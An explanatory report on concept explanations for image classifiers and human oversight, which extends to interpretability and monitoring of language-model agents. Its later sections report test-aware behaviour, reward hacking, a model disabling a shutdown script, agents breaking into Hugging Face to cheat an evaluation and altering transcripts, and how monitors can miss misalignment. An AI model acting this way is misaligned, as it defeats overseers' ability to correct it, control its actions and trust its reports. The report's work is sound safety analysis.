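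Access to the model's internals helped on this task. With the better of the two rules, the audit brought the erased concept back in 40% of test pictures on average. A search over the random noise from which each picture starts, without changing the activations, brought it back in 4%. The sparse autoencoder was not always necessary. Adding the plain average difference between activations worked in 20% of pictures overall, but for artistic styles it worked in 37%, compared with 24% for the autoencoder. Earlier researchers had also brought erased concepts back by changing the text input, so an auditor should try that too.

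Ordinary prompts are still the obvious first test, because in about a fifth of the cases that Shi and colleagues considered for the audit, the edited generator drew the erased concept when they asked for it.

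## Do people oversee image models better with concept explanations?

The researchers who found faults in image models usually had plenty of time, access to the network and some idea of what to look for, while a doctor deciding whether to believe one diagnosis usually has little time and no such access. Studies with lay people and clinicians suggest that concept explanations help people predict the output of a model that relies on an obvious cue, and make them slightly more likely to follow the model's correct answers. There is much weaker evidence that the explanations help people reject its wrong answers.

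### What a fair test measures

People who understand a model should be able to predict its answers on new pictures, including its mistakes, and people who oversee it well should accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Asking people whether they trust the model or find its explanations clear doesn't measure either ability.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 skin lesions as melanoma or harmless and gets 80 right. Without explanations, a doctor accepts 60 of the 80 right answers (75%) and 10 of the 20 wrong ones (50%). The doctor rejects the other 10 wrong answers, which gives the right diagnosis because there are only two possible answers. In total, the doctor gets 60 + 10 = 70 lesions right.

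Now suppose an explanation makes the doctor more trusting and raises both acceptance rates by 15 points. The doctor accepts 72 right answers and 13 wrong ones, and gets 72 + 7 = 79 lesions right. The doctor's accuracy has risen, but oversight has not improved. The doctor now catches seven errors instead of ten, and could have got 80 lesions right by accepting every answer without looking. The gap between the two acceptance rates is still 25 points, so the doctor is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the classifier were right only half the time, the extra trust would not change the doctor's accuracy, which would stay at 62.5%.

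A useful explanation widens the gap between the share of right answers the doctor accepts and the share of wrong ones. If the doctor accepted 72 right answers and only five wrong ones, 87 diagnoses would be correct, more than the classifier gets right alone.

### Predicting what a classifier will do

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, asked 1,150 people recruited online to learn how a classifier behaves. Participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, and some groups also saw heat maps. They then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without any heat maps, and repeated the whole exercise twice. The score for each type of explanation is

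utility = accuracy after training with explanations ÷ accuracy after training without them

One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another sorted leaves from two plant families that lay people can't easily tell apart. The third often confused two species of fox. The first and third classifiers were wrong on half the pictures, so participants who named the actual animal would do badly.

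Heat maps helped with the first two tasks, where the best scored 1.34 and 1.13, but not with the fox task. Colin and colleagues suspect this is because a heat map can highlight a fox's ear without showing what about the ear matters. Concepts are supposed to supply this information, so the fox task should have been a good test for them.

Fel and colleagues ran the same tasks with CRAFT, their method for discovering concepts. For huskies and wolves, participants correctly predicted 94% of the classifier's answers, compared with 62% without explanations, a utility of 1.53. For leaves the utility was 1.15, barely above the best heat map. Concepts did not help with foxes, where they had seemed most necessary. Participants got 52% right with concepts and 60% without, a utility of 0.87.

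The husky result is encouraging because relying on snow is much like relying on a ruler. But it comes from a task with two classes and one strong cue, and the concepts weren't solely responsible for it. CRAFT also shows where each concept appears in a picture, and without those maps its utility was 1.38, close to that of the best ordinary heat map. The comparison figures also match those in the earlier study, so Fel and colleagues seem to have reused its groups instead of recruiting new ones.

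Colin and colleagues also checked whether a standard automatic measure of faithfulness could replace tests on people. The measure removes the pixels that a heat map ranks highest and records how far the class score falls. The heat maps that did best on this measure were not the most useful to participants, and some were among the least useful. A developer therefore can't assume that a faithful explanation will help people.

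### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues, whose explanation for "bedroom" listed 37 concepts, tested how many concepts people can handle. They gave 125 people either explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts or ten example pictures for each class. Participants in the concept groups marked which concepts they saw in a picture, and a program used their marks to work out which of four classes the explanation favoured.

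| Explanation | Share of the concepts present that people recognised | Median time per picture | Correct predictions of the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | Not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

The concept groups predicted the model slightly better than the group with example pictures, but with about 30 people per group and large differences between individuals, the gap could easily be due to chance. The test also favored concept explanations, because it used only pictures where applying the explanation correctly gave the model's actual answer.

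Most participants preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend no more than 32. That limit seems high for a doctor in a clinic, because participants missed more of the concepts at 16 than at 8.

Even a short list of concepts can be wrong, because the concepts depend on which labelled pictures are used to find them. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier using two collections of labelled pictures. The main concepts for "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink with one collection, but were "plaything" and "road" with the other. Network Dissection gave very different labels to 60 of 123 units depending on the collection. One unit's label changed from "pool table" to "horse". Two overseers could therefore get different reasons for the same answer from the same network. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest using pictures similar to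 the ones the network trained on, though few suitable collections exist.

They also found that many concepts are harder for a network to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. For "bathroom", the five most important concepts in one explanation included a toilet, a shower and a bathtub, and all five were harder for a network to recognise than a bathroom. If a network is better at recognising bathrooms than toilets, it probably doesn't recognise a bathroom by first finding the toilet. A person would still find the explanation convincing, because people might justify the answer the same way.

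### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people judge a model's answers. The 950 participants saw heat maps or prototypes, which are patches of training pictures that a model compares with the new picture. Neither is a named concept, but prototypes are similar.

In one task, participants saw a single answer with its explanation and decided whether the answer was correct. With a common type of heat map, they accepted 72.4% of right answers about bird species and 67.2% of wrong ones. With one of the prototype models, the figures were 73.2% and 53.6%. In a harder task, participants saw explanations for four answers and tried to choose the correct one. With the same heat maps, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the model was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong, about as often as by guessing.

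These results show that people often believe wrong answers that come with explanations, but not that the explanations caused the belief, because no group judged the answers without them. *HIVE* also simplified the prototype models. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* hid the activation values and so didn't follow how the models reach an answer.

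Participants still liked having explanations. Before they would switch to a model without them, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. This is worrying because they were willing to give up the most accuracy in the situations where a less accurate model would do the most harm.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on named concepts and includes the missing comparison groups. It reports two studies with 705 people in total. In the image study, each person sorted ten pictures of sparrows into two species. One group had no help, and a second saw only the model's answer. A third also saw which of six concepts, such as "striped chest", the model had detected, and a fourth could change those concepts and watch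 the answer update. The model was right on eight of each person's ten pictures.

| Help | Accuracy overall | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Model's answer | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Answer and concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The three approximate figures are calculated from the other two columns and could be off by four or five points because of rounding. Both concept groups did significantly better overall than people without help, but not significantly better than people who saw only the model's answer.

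The last column suggests why an overall score can mislead. Compared with showing the answer alone, adding concepts seems to have made people about five points more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. The gap between how often they accepted right and wrong answers stayed at about 40 points, as in the example of the over-trusting doctor. Editable concepts may have widened it to 49. However, the study used only four pictures that the model got wrong, and none of the differences between groups on those pictures was statistically significant.

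The other study used emails instead of images and got the opposite result. When the model wrongly classified an email as fraudulent or legitimate, people who saw concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. It is too early to conclude that concepts generally make people accept more or fewer errors.

Editing seems promising for people who use it. In the sparrow study, participants changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong and only 5% of those it got right. But 35% of the people who could edit never did. Excluding them raised the group's accuracy to 86%, significantly above that of the group that saw only answers. This may be because the people who chose to edit were more motivated, although excluding those who never edited made no difference in the email study.

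### Studies with dermatologists

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested a classifier that explains its answers with features dermatologists already use. According to *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, 116 clinicians took part. The explanations raised the clinicians' confidence and their trust in the system, but did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount compared with the same kind of help without explanations.

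A second study did find a gain. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images each, first with the classifier's answers alone and then with explanations. Their average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Experience made no clear difference to the benefit.

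The gain is less than half an image per dermatologist. Everyone saw the same images again in the second phase, so some of the gain may come from the second look rather than the explanations. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors rarely remember medical images, but that evidence comes from radiology. The average also combines cases where the classifier was right with cases where it was wrong. The classifier scored 86.5% on the larger test set that supplied the images, so a dermatologist who always agreed with it might have done at least as well as the average participant.

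Eye tracking gave no sign that explanations saved the dermatologists effort. When they agreed with the classifier, their eyes stopped at an average of 14.2 points per image with plain answers and 16.7 with explanations. When they disagreed, the averages were 19.6 and 22.7. This suggests that they looked harder at doubtful cases, as an overseer should, with or without explanations.

A smaller study let experts change the concepts. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked 12 people with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten images each with a concept bottleneck model that was right on 70% of them. The experts agreed with the model's original answer in 66% of the 32 cases where they changed a concept, and in 82% of the other 88 cases.

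Furby and colleagues think this suggests that editing brings trust closer to the model's real accuracy. But experts may have edited the concepts because they already disagreed with the model. Agreeing with a model 70% of the time also doesn't help if experts agree when it is wrong, and those who edited were about as accurate as those who didn't (78.6% and 78.0%). Everyone had the model's help and its concepts, so the study can't show whether the concepts helped more than the model's answer alone.

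The same researchers had 104 lay people play blackjack with an image model that read the cards and suggested moves. Showing players the concepts did improve their play. With the more accurate of two models, they chose the best move 91.0% of the time with concepts and 84.6% without. Letting players edit the concepts made them agree with the model more often but did not clearly improve their accuracy further. Furby and colleagues warn of misplaced trust.

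In both studies, people's edits often made the concepts more accurate without improving the model's final answer. Earlier researchers found larger benefits when a program replaced wrong concepts with the correct labels. Real users make only a few corrections and may choose concepts that have little effect on the answer.

Some clinicians may not want explanations. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) followed the development of a system that estimates infants' risk of cerebral palsy. Interviewees said that the clinicians hadn't demanded detailed explanations and that the system's output alone had convinced them. The clinicians used a graph of the system's estimate for each five-second window, and for one infant they concluded that the risk was low although the system put it at 76%. This shows that clinicians can disagree with a system without knowing its concepts, though a single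 case doesn't show that they were right.

### False assurance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An explanation gives false assurance if it strengthens that tendency when the output is wrong. This can happen even when nobody designed the explanation to mislead.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reviews clinical experiments and concludes that almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. It describes a study by Xu and colleagues that compared several types of explanation for skin diagnoses, including explanations written by language models. Lay people showed more automation bias when they had explanations, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. This matters for products that patients use at home, because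 the people least able to check an explanation seem most likely to believe it.

A model can also pick up its overseer's blind spots. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) examined SkinCon, a widely used set of skin images with concept labels that Furby and colleagues had trained their model on. For the same disease, the odds that an image was labelled with redness were 0.17 times as high for dark skin as for light skin. If half the images of light skin had that label, only about 15% of the images of dark skin would.

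Redness can be harder to see on dark skin, so the people who labelled the images may have missed it. Li and colleagues found that a concept model trained on these labels repeated the pattern on new images. A doctor who overlooks redness on a dark-skinned patient could then check the concept list, find no redness there and feel more certain, even though the model learned from people who may have made the same mistake.

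Showing fewer concepts may reduce false assurance. The 2025 study by Chanda and colleagues showed dermatologists only the classifier's highest-confidence explanation, whereas the 2024 study showed all of them, including doubtful ones. Chanda and colleagues think this partly explains why only the later study found a significant gain in accuracy. But the later study also had a more accurate classifier and gave participants fewer other tasks, so it's hard to know how much the shorter explanation contributed. Hiding doubtful concepts could also do harm if the doctor needs to know about the doubt.

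A model can also state its uncertainty. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier that represents each class with a few features, often five or fewer, and can answer with a set of classes when it is uncertain which one is right. In the paper's example, a cowbird's red eye is barely visible, so the model finds the features shared by several black birds and returns that group instead of a single species.

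The method, called conformal prediction, chooses the size of the set using pictures with known answers. The program scores how badly each class fits a picture. To be right 90% of the time, it might take 1,000 of these pictures and find the cut-off that the correct class scores at or below in 900 of them. For a new picture, it returns every class that scores at or below the cut-off. The set will contain the correct class about 90% of the time, as long as new pictures resemble the old ones.

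That guarantee is an average. If a tenth of patients have dark skin, a system could include the right diagnosis for only 54% of them and 94% of everyone else, and still reach 90% overall. A developer would need to check each group separately.

*ReCAP* (2026) presents a method that queries concepts one at a time and allows for the model getting a concept wrong or declining to judge it. The method's explanations were shorter and much more reliable than those of comparable methods, with no loss of accuracy. The paper also found that a correct diagnosis can come with an unreliable explanation, so developers should test the two separately.

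Letting a classifier abstain from the diagnosis itself could help even if people never get better at spotting its errors. Suppose the classifier that gets 80 of 100 lesions right abstains on 15, ten of which it would have got wrong. A doctor who accepts every diagnosis it gives will now accept ten wrong ones instead of 20. The doctor will know which 15 lesions are left and have to diagnose them without help.

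### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisation using them, such as a hospital, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions for each system must cover its accuracy, its known risks and limitations, and the measures for human oversight. Where applicable, they must also describe any features that help explain the system's output.

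Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for a person to decide on
- interpret the output correctly, for example with the interpretation tools available
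- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, The National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

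Neither article requires a concept explanation. One could help meet the duty to make the output interpretable, and it counts as the kind of interpretation tool Article 14 mentions. It wouldn't replace the accuracy figures or the list of known limitations, and it doesn't enable anyone to override or stop the system.

The duty on automation bias is the hardest to reconcile with the evidence, because an explanation that makes wrong answers more convincing could increase that bias. A developer could add a written warning, but that wouldn't show that doctors will catch more errors. A stronger case for compliance would include a test of how often the intended users accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, with and without the explanation. The Act doesn't specify such a test, but it's hard to see how else a developer could show that oversight with concept explanations is effective.

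## Do the lessons from image models carry over to the most capable AI systems?

The doctors and volunteers in these studies judged models that mostly give one answer about one picture. The most capable AI systems in late 2026 are language models that work as agents. They write out their reasoning, run programs, read the results and decide what to do next. Researchers have applied the methods from image models to these systems, and in a few cases have learned something from a model's internals that they couldn't see in its answers. But the methods can't yet show that a leading model has no serious fault, and simpler methods often work as well.

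### What changes with a language model

Dreyer and colleagues examined a layer of the melanoma classifier with 512 units, few enough for a person to look through. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that its researchers found over 30 million features, or dictionary entries, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized language model. Checking the labels at one minute each would take someone working full time about 250 years. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million is at most 3% of the total.

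Agents also carry out long tasks. Each step can look harmless even if the whole sequence does damage, so an overseer has to judge the steps together. False alarms add up too. If a monitor for deception wrongly flags one step in 1,000 and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 2,000 steps is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%.

Many of the concepts that matter most can't be shown in a picture. An auditor who wants a concept vector for rulers can collect photographs of rulers, but examples of "deceiving the user" have to be texts, and the same false sentence could be a lie, an honest mistake or a line in a story. To label it correctly, a researcher needs to know what the model had represented as true, which is partly what the concept vector was supposed to reveal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a lie detector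 that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a test made of such admissions but miss deception without them, just as an image classifier that recognises horses by the watermark would miss horses in photographs without it.

Finally, a language model may detect that someone is testing it and behave better for that reason. An ordinary image classifier doesn't treat photographs differently just because an auditor chose them.

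### Methods that carry over

The basic tools work much the same way on text. Researchers get a concept vector by comparing a language model's activations on texts that have a property with its activations on texts that don't. Sparse autoencoders produced the 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and some of these features represent concepts that could never have come from an image, such as "genres of music that express discontent". An AI system wrote the feature labels.

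Researchers can trace links between concepts too, as Kowal and colleagues did for "tow truck". Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to activate "Austin".

Causal tests also carry over. When Anthropic's researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. This shows that the feature can affect the model's answers, but not how much it normally affects them. The audits of erased concepts in image generators had the same weakness, because adding a direction can supply information that the model wasn't using.

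Some researchers who studied image models have since studied more capable AI systems. Matthew Kowal and Thomas Fel, who worked on the Visual Concept Connectome and CRAFT, are among the researchers behind Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026). Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, for example by finding the answer key. The researchers found an internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and trained probes to detect it as the model works.

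"Know" may be too strong a word, since a probe could be responding to the presence of an answer key rather than to recognition of cheating. That would matter less for monitoring the model than for explaining it, provided the probe still worked in new situations. Such signals don't always generalise. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) cites a 2021 study of BERT, an older language model, in which a neuron seemed to encode one simple concept until researchers tried a different dataset. Henry, who builds probes, says he hasn't yet shown that his hold up against agents that have learned they are being read.

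### A model that suspected a test

The best-known use of internal evidence in a safety assessment concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's pre-release tests, the model took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios designed to elicit it. According to Henry, its responses described the scenario as a possible test in more than 80% of cases. The perfect score might therefore have shown only how the model behaves when it treats a scenario as a test.

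Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that might represent this suspicion. They got some by taking pairs of simple sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and subtracting the activations for one from those for the other. They then ran the scenarios again while moving the model's activations away from these directions.

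Suspicion appeared less often in the model's output, and with some directions the model took the misaligned action in up to 8–9% of cases, though the rate was 0–5% in most settings. Random directions had neither effect, so disturbing the network alone doesn't explain the change.

A score of 0 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so the lowest of these results may not differ from the original, though the highest probably do. But 8% is close to the maximum from several attempts, and Nanda and colleagues give only that figure, which makes the effect look more uniform than it was. Even the worst setting was no worse than the model's predecessor, at about 11%.

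The two accounts also explain the perfect score differently. Nanda and colleagues write that the model deliberately chose the most ethical action in order to pass. According to Henry, Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. The steering experiment can't easily show which explanation is right, because removing the model's suspicion that it was being tested would lower the score in both cases.

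The model had written down its suspicions, so anyone reading its outputs could have seen that the test was unreliable. Researchers needed white-box access only for the internal evidence, which helped them estimate how much that mattered.

Suspicion is harder to detect when a model doesn't write it down. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences. It uses two copies of the language model under study. The first turns an activation vector into a written description, and the second estimates the vector from that description alone. Training adjusts both copies to make the estimate as close as possible to the original vector.

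Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Someone reading only the model's outputs would have missed these cases. The researchers had to check the findings with other methods, because the tool's training rewards descriptions that allow a vector to be reconstructed accurately, whether or not they are true. A description's wording could help reconstruct the vector and still mislead a reader. Concept bottleneck models have a similar problem when a score for "ruler" carries information about the lesion.

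### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers planted triggers in image classifiers to measure how often an audit finds a fault. Anthropic has done the same in a blind audit of a language model. A "red team" planted a fault in the model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" had to work out what was wrong. Amodei reports that multiple blue teams succeeded and that some of them used interpretability tools productively.

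This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the teams needed the tools. They might have found the fault by questioning the model or searching its training data. To find out, researchers would have to compare them with similar teams that didn't have the tools, using many more teams than a company can easily recruit. If three of four teams succeeded with the tools and two of four without, the difference would be a single team, which could be chance.

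AI agents can repeat an audit much more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a benchmark in which agents investigate an intentionally misaligned model from start to finish. Agents that could read the translated activations did better than those using the comparison methods, and could succeed even without the model's training data. This matters because outside auditors will rarely get that data.

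An auditor who finds nothing in a real model is in a harder position than a blue team, which knows there is something to find. Suppose one model in five has a serious hidden fault, and an audit catches 75% of such faults and never raises a false alarm. Of 100 models, the audit would clear 80 sound ones and five faulty ones, so a cleared model would have a 6% chance of being faulty. If the audit catches 75% of planted faults but only 30% of the natural ones found in real models, that chance rises to 15%. Casper and colleagues warned that planted triggers in image models are probably easier to find than natural faults. Nobody has a good estimate of the difference for language models.

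### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team hoped they would make any activation vector readable, and measured progress by how well they rebuilt the activations from a few entries. Nanda and colleagues, who work on the team, now regard this as a serious tactical error, because a better reconstruction score didn't show what anyone could use the autoencoder for.

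Researchers learned more from testing sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable autoencoder entries would work better than an ordinary probe on texts unlike its training examples. This was mostly false. Results were similarly poor for unlearning, which means removing specific knowledge from a model. Sparse autoencoders also failed to beat simple steering vectors at suppressing Sonnet 4.5's suspicion that it was being tested, despite years of work intended partly to find cleaner concept directions.

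The team reduced its work on autoencoders but did find them useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal or internal signs of whether it knows facts about a particular person or place. When an auditor already knows what to look for, Nanda and colleagues think it is better to build a dataset of examples and train a probe. Klotz and colleagues' results for vision models support this, because ordinary probes matched human labels better than any of their autoencoders did.

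In December 2025 the team announced that it had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. It would instead work on specific safety problems and judge each project by a "proxy task", a measurable task on a current model that stands in for the real goal, such as making a model behave in a test as it would elsewhere. It would also try the simplest methods first.

Its study of shutdown resistance is a good example. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer environment when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation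 without examining its activations.

Concept analysis might have misled the researchers here. They could easily have taken a direction linked to "avoiding shutdown" as evidence of a desire to survive, whereas changing the prompt directly tested a more ordinary explanation.

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, still expects partial understanding to help. The summary of his July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be enough to "muddle through", if other techniques fill the gaps. A monitor that misses a known concept one time in ten may catch it at the next step, but watching for longer won't help if the concept is among the 10% that nobody has found.

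### When written reasoning shows less

The Gemini study worked because the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, showed that it was confused. Developers are now less sure that written reasoning will remain this revealing. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it too had shifted towards present-day safety work. The team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Its current work includes monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

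More of a model's reasoning may now happen without appearing in the text it writes. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

These findings are evidence that overseers need internal monitoring, but not that it works. Google DeepMind's team changed direction partly because a method it favoured had produced disappointing results, while Lindsey mostly describes growing demand. Both teams now judge their work more by what it contributes to safety in the near term.

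OpenAI already uses probes on its models' activations for routine monitoring. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists these probes as "Layer 0" of the company's system, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further stage of automated investigation. People then respond to what the system finds.

A probe is a sensible first layer because it takes little compute, but it isn't enough by itself. Suppose agents take a million actions, 100 of them misaligned, and a probe catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 90 misaligned actions and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. The later layers then have about 10,000 actions to check instead of a million. If they check only what the probe flags, they will miss the other ten misaligned actions.

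### The Hugging Face investigation

A serious incident in July 2026 shows how investigators work. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done.

The published evidence seems to be entirely text. According to Henry, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning, along with the agents' message board. He reports that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear in neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's 51-page report. METR couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's researchers couldn't either. OpenAI may have done internal analysis that it kept private, but the absence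 of these words makes it unlikely that either report relied on any.

OpenAI was at least interested in the possibility that the lessons carry over. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that the company's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused the security breaches.

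Internal evidence probably wasn't necessary to stop the break-in. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. If that is right, sceptics of interpretability can fairly point out that an existing, simpler method would have been enough.

The case for internal evidence is stronger for explaining the agents' behaviour afterwards. METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were all small, but METR couldn't rule out having missed more skilful ones. An independent record of the model's activations could have helped to check the doubtful passages. But such a record has to be saved while the model runs, and Henry accepts that storing everything a model computes isn't feasible. He suggests probes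 for selected concepts, which means choosing the concepts before anyone knows what the incident will be.

Lindsey says Anthropic's team has invested heavily in such investigations since its own models were involved in incidents, including cyber exploits against real people and systems. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and developers can usually study their own models' internals directly.

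### What outside assessors can see

Outside evaluators depend on the developer for that kind of access. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents their work as independent evaluation of the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems.

Goodfire's task is the one most directly concerned with model internals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that Goodfire's researchers will analyse internals to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings as the work progresses. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work could still make the models safer, but an assessor who helps fix a model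 is not in the best position to tell the public whether it is safe.

The other assessors act more like auditors. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the reasoning behind such behaviour could be detected. Its access includes training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors may have missed.

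Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week review of alignment evaluations. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models and read their raw chains of thought, along with selected evaluations and many past transcripts. The published terms don't mention activations. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

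Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the promise. This matters especially for interpretability, because an assessor with only transcripts can't repeat the steering test on Sonnet 4.5 or check whether a developer's probe works.

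As a partial substitute, Henry proposes running a smaller open model on the same inputs and reading its activations. This might show that many models classify a prompt as a test, but it couldn't show how the closed model had classified it. The smaller model might also lack a hidden objective that came from the closed model's own training.

### Would understanding make these models safer?

Amodei makes the best-known case that understanding a model's internals would make oversight safer. Developers choose how a model learns but not the mechanisms it ends up with, so they can't reliably predict its behaviour. Outward behaviour is especially poor evidence about deception, because a deceptive model would try to behave well when questioned. He wants something like an MRI scan for AI, which would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems before release. Developers could then correct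 the model and scan it again.

This will be hard on Amodei's own timetable. He would bet strongly on such a scan within five to ten years, but he also thinks developers could have the equivalent of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aims for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei therefore calls for more research and for export controls on chips, which he hopes would give democracies a large enough lead to use some of it for safety. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since he says it will try to use interpretability to gain an advantage over competitors.

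Nanda and colleagues can't rule out that the more ambitious research would succeed with enough time, but they consider near-complete reverse-engineering still far out of reach. One commenter on their article calls the disappointing outcome "entirely foreseeable" and had left interpretability out of an earlier list of research priorities for that reason. The commenter blames the field for deferring too much to its leading figures. Another critic objects to the new strategy, arguing that scientists rarely know in advance how a major discovery will be useful, so a field that demands practical results within a few years may never understand intelligence well enough to control it.

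Much of the disagreement depends on what overseers need from interpretability. Present methods are nowhere near good enough to prove that a model is safe, but even a mediocre method can be valuable as an additional warning signal if it makes different mistakes from the others. Suppose reading transcripts catches 80% of serious incidents and an internal probe catches 50%. If their failures are independent, the two together miss 10%, half as many as reading transcripts alone. If the probe catches only incidents that reading transcripts already catches, the two still miss 20%. Developers should therefore report how many problems a probe finds that other methods miss, as well as its overall accuracy.

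In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They argue that standard safety training and testing, which rely on a model's behaviour, are not robust to sophisticated failures such as a model that only appears to share its developers' goals. They say it is unclear whether current interpretability methods are suitable or sufficient for such failures. They treat interpretability as one approach among many and discuss how to combine it with behavioural tests.

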